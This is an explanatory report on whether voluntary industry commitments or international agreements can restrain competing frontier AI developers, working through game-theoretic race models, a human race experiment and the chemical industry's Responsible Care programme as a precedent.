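# Market self-regulation and international regulation of AI development under competition

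## Self-regulation, international rules and the case for each

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and capital, and the states that host them compete for economic and military advantage. Self-regulation means rules that companies set and enforce for themselves, alone or as an industry, without legal compulsion. International regulation means rules that states agree on and then apply to the companies on their territory. Both require a competitor to hold back while its rivals might not. People disagree about whether either can work for AI, and about how much regulation has to come from national law instead.

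The disagreement mostly concerns a small group of frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest current capability. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The group is small because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys research and makes no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. According to the report, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so any international rule depends heavily on those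 two governments.

### A cost that falls on outsiders

The economic case for regulating AI starts from the externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals used the company's Claude models in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. When a customer buys access to Claude and uses it to attack a business's network, the business bears a cost from a sale in which it had no part.

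More capable AI models increase both the possible gains and the possible losses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only about 50 organisations access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Who Pays?*, Emma Surnow, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that demand for Claude and Anthropic's valuation both rose after the announcement. Surnow adds that the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks may fall on small and foreign firms, which have neither access to the best models nor the staff to use them. Such firms also have little time to react. By Surnow's figures, the time between a software flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. The same models help defenders find and repair flaws, so some outsiders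 gain as well.

Invented numbers show why a developer might still release too early. Suppose a month of extra testing would spare outsiders $90 million of expected damage. The month costs the developer $5 million in wages and computing, and another $15 million in sales that go to a rival that does not wait. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, testing saves it $9 million and costs it $20 million, and it releases at once. In symbols, it tests only when

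*sD > c + r*

where *D* is the damage that testing would avert, *s* the share of that damage the developer expects to pay for, *c* the direct cost of testing and *r* the revenue it loses to rivals in the meantime. Economists call the outcome a market failure: everyone follows their own interest and the total comes out worse than it need be.

There are two ways to change the decision. If the developer had to pay for a third of the damage, testing would save it $30 million and it would test. If the rival had to wait too, the developer would keep the $15 million, and testing would be worth the remaining $5 million cost even if the developer paid for only a tenth of the damage. Liability changes *s*, and a rule that applies to every competitor changes *r*. A reputation for safety can also change *r*, reducing the loss or even turning it into a gain, if customers prefer the careful company.

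Experts see the same mismatch in many AI risks besides cyberattacks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

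### From a company's pledge to a treaty

Rules for AI differ in compulsion (what happens to a company that ignores them) and in reach (how many of its competitors they cover).

| Form | Reach | What backs it | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's policy | That company | Its reputation | Safety frameworks, which tie the development or release of models to capability thresholds and safeguards |
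| Joint pledge | The companies that sign, in any country | Reputation, pressure from whoever brokered it | The commitments 16 developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 |
| National or EU law | Companies operating or selling in the jurisdiction | Fines, courts, sometimes a power to block a product | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53, on transparency |
| International reporting scheme or declaration | Those who choose to take part | Diplomatic pressure | The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework |
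| Treaty | States that ratify it, and through their laws the companies they host | Verification, and penalties the other parties are willing to impose | Drafts only, for limits on frontier development |

Rules that reach more countries are not necessarily more binding. The Seoul pledge applied across borders but had no legal force, while SB 53 is legally binding but is the law of only one US state. A treaty could in principle be both international and binding, but no authority stands above the countries that sign it, so they have to police one another. Verification (the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement) is therefore much more important for a treaty than for a domestic law, which inspectors can enforce with a warrant.

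Some arrangements fall between self-regulation and binding rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Six companies and the US president signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

### How a market might contain harm without new rules

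A market can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, or reward it for avoiding harm, in several ways. Each depends on a condition that may or may not hold for AI.

Customers can switch to a safer supplier only if they can tell which supplier is safer and care about the harm in question. A hospital that buys an AI system cares a great deal about whether it invents drug doses, but much less about whether the same model helps a stranger break into someone else's network. It is also hard to tell which supplier is safer. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about training data, internal tests and safety problems private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) points out that Anthropic published striking successes for Mythos but no false-alarm rate. Without that rate, outsiders could not tell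 whether the successes were typical.

Staff probably have more leverage, because few people can build frontier models and every developer wants them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects among customers and in the media. He calls the result a race to the top, in which rivals each raise their standards because customers, staff or investors reward it. This depends on recruits who can see the practice from outside and will give up something for it, in a market where top engineers can command pay in the eight or nine figures. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and he offers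 no data.

Investors can refuse to fund a reckless company, but they have a financial reason to do so only if harm to outsiders lowers the value of their shares before they plan to sell. In Surnow's account of Mythos, by contrast, the model that raised the threat also raised its maker's valuation.

Courts can order a company to compensate the people it harms, which raises *s* directly. But the victim has to trace the damage to something the developer did, and the law has to make the developer liable for it, and neither is settled. A harmful act may involve a model developer, an application builder and a user, and Bengio and colleagues observe that it is difficult to tie the result to one design choice. Surnow found no clear precedent even for ordinary software. SolarWinds did not have to pay for a major attack that its product spread in 2020. Cases against OpenAI over its models' actions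 are still ongoing.

Insurers could charge careless developers more and inspect them before offering cover. But developers have little to insure unless courts are likely to make them pay for harm, and insurers need some way to estimate losses that have few precedents. Very large losses are a problem for both courts and insurers. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practice continues. These figures are averages of expert judgments, not measured frequencies.

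### Competition between firms, and between states

A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues list this trade-off between speed and safety among the market failures that make AI hard to govern. At worst, it leads to a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower their standards because a firm that kept its standards high alone would fall behind. A government can address this within its own borders by imposing the same delay on every developer. Firms cannot always agree to a delay themselves, even when they want to, because competition law limits agreements between rivals.

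States have no government above them to impose the delay. Bengio and colleagues describe countries weighing safety measures against their own progress in AI, particularly when they believe others are not taking comparable measures. Competition between companies and competition between states also reinforce each other. A company facing a national rule can warn that the rule will help a foreign competitor, or it can move the work to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage). International coordination would reduce both problems, but Bengio and colleagues mention drawbacks such as lost sovereignty, long negotiations between countries with different priorities, and fewer chances to try out different rules and see which work.

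The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study scored competitive dynamics among developers and states 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from these dynamics within five years at 16.6%. They were more hopeful about a scenario with pragmatic safety measures, in which they put the chance at 10% or less, while five other risks stayed above 10%.

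At either level, the strength of an agreement to hold back depends on what each party gives up by complying, whether rivals can see who is complying, and what happens to a party that breaks the agreement.

Twelve companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether such frameworks reduce harm. Most of the frameworks are recent, little public information about them is available, and there is no standard outside audit. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, they rarely set a numerical limit on risk. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. This does not show that voluntary measures fail, and Bengio and colleagues were almost as cautious about the new laws, which they considered too recent to assess in detail.

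### Four positions

**Voluntary commitments suffice for now.** President Donald Trump is the most powerful supporter of this view. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that, at the signing of the White House accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and described a race with China that has no second place. On this view, the leading country has the most to lose by slowing down, and the accord's steps can still be made law later. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise treats onerous regulation as an obstacle to American leadership. A second argument for waiting does not depend on China. Regulators who write rules before a danger is clear may burden every company and still fail to address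 the danger.

**Companies can compete on safety, with law behind them.** That second argument once persuaded Amodei, who favoured little more than disclosure rules while the risks were still vague. He changed his mind after Mythos. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, on the pattern of aviation safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still argued that AI companies should compete on safety, and also proposed ways to slow the advance of AI capabilities. The reasoning is that a company that takes a precaution and still prospers shows that the precaution is compatible with commercial success. Other companies then find it harder to refuse, and a legislature can require it of those that do.

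**Binding national law must come first.** Amodei's September essay cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a model for outside evaluators at AI companies. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that they are backed by large fines. Without the government, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, because evaluators would either take the industry's money or hope for a job there. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, commends Anthropic for holding back its Mythos model but warns policymakers not to assume that other developers will do the same.

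Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that only a verified treaty can work. They expect that an AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a company or country that stops alone mainly changes who builds it first. They therefore want states to ban the development of such AI worldwide and put the specialised chips it needs under international monitoring, so that each government can check that the others are complying.

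## Models and experiments on races between AI developers

When an AI developer weighs another month of testing against lost sales, its rival is making the same calculation, so each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Game theory studies such choices. Economists have used it to work out when competing AI developers would hold back, and most of their disagreements appear in an example simple enough to work through by hand.

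### Two labs and one prize

In this example with invented numbers, two labs compete for a prize of 100, and each works either carefully or fast. If both work the same way, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 20% chance. A disaster destroys the prize, and each lab also loses *D*. *D* now stands for a lab's own loss, and harm to outsiders comes in later.

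Set *D* = 100.

- If both are careful, each lab wins without a disaster with probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, which is worth 49. The 0.02 chance of disaster costs 2, leaving 47 each.
- If both are fast, each wins safely with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, worth 40. The 0.2 chance of disaster costs 20, leaving 20 each.
- If one is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164, which costs each lab 16.4. The fast lab wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ends up with 64 − 16.4 = 47.6. The careful one wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 and ends up with 19.6 − 16.4 = 3.2.

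| A lab's expected payoff | Rival careful | Rival fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 47 | 3.2 |
| Fast | 47.6 | 20 |

Working fast gives a lab a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 20 rather than 3.2 if the rival also works fast, and 47.6 rather than 47 if it doesn't. So both labs work fast and get 20, although each would get 47 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Both labs working fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its own choice alone.

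Against a careful rival, though, speed gains only 0.6, so a slightly costlier disaster reverses the comparison. For any *D*, two careful labs get 49 − 0.02*D* each and two fast labs get 40 − 0.2*D* each. In a mixed race the fast lab gets 64 − 0.164*D* and the careful one 19.6 − 0.164*D*. Care is the better reply to a careful rival when

49 − 0.02*D* > 64 − 0.164*D*, so when *D* is above about 104.

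Care is the better reply to a fast rival when

19.6 − 0.164*D* > 40 − 0.2*D*, so when *D* is above about 567.

If the loss a lab itself expects is above 567, it works carefully whatever its rival does, and the labs don't need an agreement. Between 104 and 567, the labs are in an assurance game, where each prefers to work carefully if and only if it expects the other to do the same. Both labs working carefully is then an equilibrium, and so is both working fast. Anything that raises a lab's own expected loss, including liability, moves the labs up this scale.

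Labs in an assurance game can still end up racing. At *D* = 120, a lab should work carefully only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will too, while at *D* = 300 it needs to be only about 25% sure. At *D* = 250, two fast labs each expect a payoff of −10, but a lab that slowed down alone would expect −21.4. Labs that have started racing may therefore carry on even though the prize is no longer worth the risk.

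Some heads of AI companies describe their position as an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. These answers committed neither company to anything, so they are weak evidence about what either would do.

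### Skill, caution and what teams know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers, as in reality, differ in ability and can choose any degree of caution. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by choosing a lower safety level.

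Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win is worth the difference, *se*. The gain is ε*se*/μ.
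3. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting more equals the cost. This gives a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), where μ is the importance of skill, *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. This probability rises with more teams or more enmity and falls when skill matters more.

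If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the second team can win only by dropping its safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level and Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the second team. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team lets the leader win only if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has to take large risks to keep it.

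In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Balancing gains against losses at each *x* gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety *s* rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster, changing one thing at a time from the top row:

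| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information raises the risk. In the top row, two teams with no information both choose a safety level of 0.5. When everything is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages only a third. Information makes lopsided races safer, but this is outweighed by the danger it adds to close ones. Public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge, however. In the bottom row, where there is less enmity, a team that knows only that it is weak takes more risk than a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities.

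This may not be a good argument against transparency, because the information in the model is about how capable rivals are, not whether they are keeping a promise. Each team also sets its safety only once and cannot respond later. An enmity of 1 is extreme too, since such a team regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

Labs have much more reason to be careful if they may race again. In the two-lab example with *D* = 100, a lab that stops being careful while its rival stays careful gains 0.6 in that race. If the rival then worked fast in every later race, the lab would lose 27 each time, so even a 3% chance of another race would keep it careful. This deterrent works only if the rival would notice the breach and another race could follow.

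Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how far this logic applies in a continuous race. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, which is above zero but below the firms' maximum speed. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

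They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always develop at full speed. In the second, which they call pacing, firms that are level advance no faster than safety does, and a firm that falls behind catches up at full speed. Profits grow at α − β when both firms race and at *g*(α − β) when both pace, so the firms are jointly better off pacing when the suitably averaged hazard of racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if profits grew by 10% a year when both raced and safety advanced at 60% of maximum speed, pacing would be better for both once the hazard reached 4% a year.

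Because each firm can also try to pull ahead alone, the jointly better outcome may not happen. The results fall into three ranges of risk, much like those for *D*. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and at high risk, only pacing is. Faster progress on safety favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

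Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A firm that can keep a new model internal and hidden from its rival for some time can build a lead before the rival responds, and a longer lag makes this more tempting. Verification would therefore have to cover unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

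*Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops can't restart, and it is less reassuring about transparency. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a certain limit. A firm at that limit can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

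Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but when it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster monitoring may at first do harm, because each firm expects to learn quickly if its rival stops and so waits for that confirmation instead of stopping first. Even faster monitoring restores the early stop. A partial improvement in transparency might therefore make things worse, though nobody has measured where real companies stand on this scale.

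### How much each cause of racing matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

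The effect of restricting computing power or other inputs depends on the same cutoff. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also allow more safety work. Dziuda therefore suggests that a government might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This approach runs against ordinary competition policy, and it assumes that firms would spend part of the extra money on safety.

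Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the separate causes. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

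Consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. If it delays alone, it removes only 1/*N* of the hazard that would disappear if all *N* labs delayed. But it pays the full price of delay, which consists of a month's discounting, *r*, and a worse chance at the prize, κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. Setting a 1/*N* share of the benefit against that price and multiplying through by *N*, the lab accepts the month only if a delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least

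*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's values, this is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule delayed all three labs together, a cut of only *r*, or 0.25%, would justify a month's delay, because one of them would still win the prize.

In the baseline, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the risk to 12%. Removing only the hazard externality, by making each lab count the whole hazard that its own research adds, lowers it to 33%. Because each effect makes the other worse, the contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on the order of removal. It is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, with an average of 65%.

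These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would put half their compute into research. The contest's importance in the results depends partly on these choices. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. At that level of risk, making each lab count the whole hazard would help more than removing the contest.

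In the same model, if all the labs had to raise their safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, they would race harder, raising research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, public information means that teams can see a rival's skill but cannot copy it. Gan points out that real open releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

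The models differ on what one careful company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, when one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and this achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

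### Competition that improves safety or delays release

Competition can encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation. An agency that pays for extra safety training suffers less of this damage per sale, so it can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore generally invests more in safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits.

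The provider of the underlying model may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that safer behaviour creates for the agencies. A legal minimum raises investment in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. The result also depends on the firm that causes an accident bearing the loss, so it does not apply to harm that falls on outsiders.

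In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had reached a similar view. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies pay for more of their safety failures.

Firms may also wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Private tests are an imperfect guide to whether the system is safe, but a release reveals this to everyone, and the firm can withdraw the system if it is unsafe. The first firm to release wins a larger share of the market. Because the firms build their systems in similar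 ways, the systems tend to be either both safe or both unsafe.

A race to the bottom here means releasing early although waiting would give the two firms more total profit. It becomes more likely as the first mover's advantage grows and as the systems become more alike. An early release is profitable only if the firm's own system is safe, and it takes customers from a rival only if the rival's system is safe too. When the systems are alike, usually both are safe or neither is. But similarity also lets a firm learn about its own system's safety from a rival's release. If private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even when both would gain from releasing immediately.

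For a given first-mover advantage, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At high enough risk, both wait, as they would if they were cooperating. Choi and colleagues also find cases in which releasing early and waiting are both equilibria, so that firms rush only because they expect the other to. They call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and it has the structure of an assurance game. These results assume that a firm can take back an unsafe system after one period, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can download.

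### A race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race between two AI companies and paid them according to their results. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played one company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps.

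In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between three groups.

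| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices | Units each if both always play Safe | Units each if both always play Unsafe | Units for always Unsafe against always Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

The last three columns give expected values and show what the players stood to lose. Considering only players who always make the same choice, the groups with a maximum setback risk of 60% or 90% were in an assurance game. Mutual safety was worth 59, and nobody could gain by always playing Unsafe against a Safe partner. These groups still chose Unsafe more than half the time. However, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race beats an all-Safe rival by half a step, at a setback risk of under 7% in the group with a 60% maximum. This may explain part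 of the result, and winning this way would be harder in a race where small differences in speed matter little.

Fernández Domingos and Han set out to test their prediction that people would play Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The group with a 10% maximum, which they added later, played Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

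The opponent's last move mattered more. In a model that also accounts for race position and the player's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe. This exploratory analysis shows only an association, but the pattern fits other experiments in which people copy their partner's last move.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind, in a model that controlled for the player's first move. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out the first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler model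 without these distinctions showed no clear effect of position. Falling behind may lead people to take more risks, but this experiment does not establish that it does.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, which leaves out the harm to others that makes AI races a public concern. The stakes were small too, since no participant could lose more than a few pounds.

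*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that large language models playing the companies in a related race game followed more extreme policies than people did. This matters because researchers are considering using such simulations to study developers' decisions. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list them among the possible designs in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*.

### What the models leave out

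Most of these models assume that care slows a developer down and earns it nothing in the market. The two-lab example is sensitive to this assumption. With *D* = 100, a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If that figure falls to 79%, perhaps because a few customers prefer the careful lab, mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Below about 65%, care is best whatever the rival does. A modest race to the top could therefore remove the dilemma, if customers or staff can see who is careful. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for real companies. Askell and colleagues point out that the usual argument requires only that money spent on safety would buy more speed elsewhere, so it can hold even if safety work also speeds up development.

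In the example, the labs also agree about the danger. If one of them believed that a fast winner causes disaster with probability 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would join a careful rival only if *D* were above 1,125, not 104. Two companies with the same payoffs can therefore be playing different games if they disagree about the risk, and the more optimistic one will see little point in a pact. Better evidence about the risk might encourage restraint as much as any change in the penalties.

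Almost all of these models and experiments leave out harm to outsiders. The benchmark in Gan's model, and the main one in Choi and colleagues', is the outcome that is best for the companies jointly. In the example, two careful labs have a combined expected payoff of 94, and a 2% chance of disaster remains. If the harm to everyone else from a disaster would exceed 4,700, even the careful race leaves society worse off, unless customers gain enough to make up the difference. Companies that fully solved their coordination problem could therefore still choose a pace that is too fast for the public.

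Real races also have more kinds of players than these models do. Han and colleagues want future models to include users and regulators, whose decisions influence companies and respond to what companies do. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each player would then be a state, which would have to restrain its own companies before it could promise anything to the other.

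## How the chemical, nuclear power and securities industries policed themselves

In several of the race models, a developer stays careful because its rivals would notice a lapse and respond. Three older American industries have used similar arrangements for decades. Chemical manufacturers adopted a joint code that carried no penalties, nuclear power companies inspect one another's plants, and stockbrokers must belong to a private body whose rules have the force of law.

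### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt.

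The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company had to keep reducing its waste but chose by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody had to check the results. One board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the first decade, and competition law restricted the other penalties it could use.

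In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether such a programme could work anyway. Embarrassment in front of other executives, new norms and the exchange of good practice might improve members' behaviour, or companies might take the credit for joining and skip the work. The study used the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare the 130 to 160 member companies, which tended to be large, with the rest.

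Companies that polluted more than their size and sector would predict were more likely to be members of the programme in 1990. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. The industry improved faster after 1990, but non-members accounted for the increase, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme existed.

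King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, a company can join to hide its poor performance (adverse selection), or a member can adopt the code on paper but make little effort to follow it (moral hazard). After an accident, either company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

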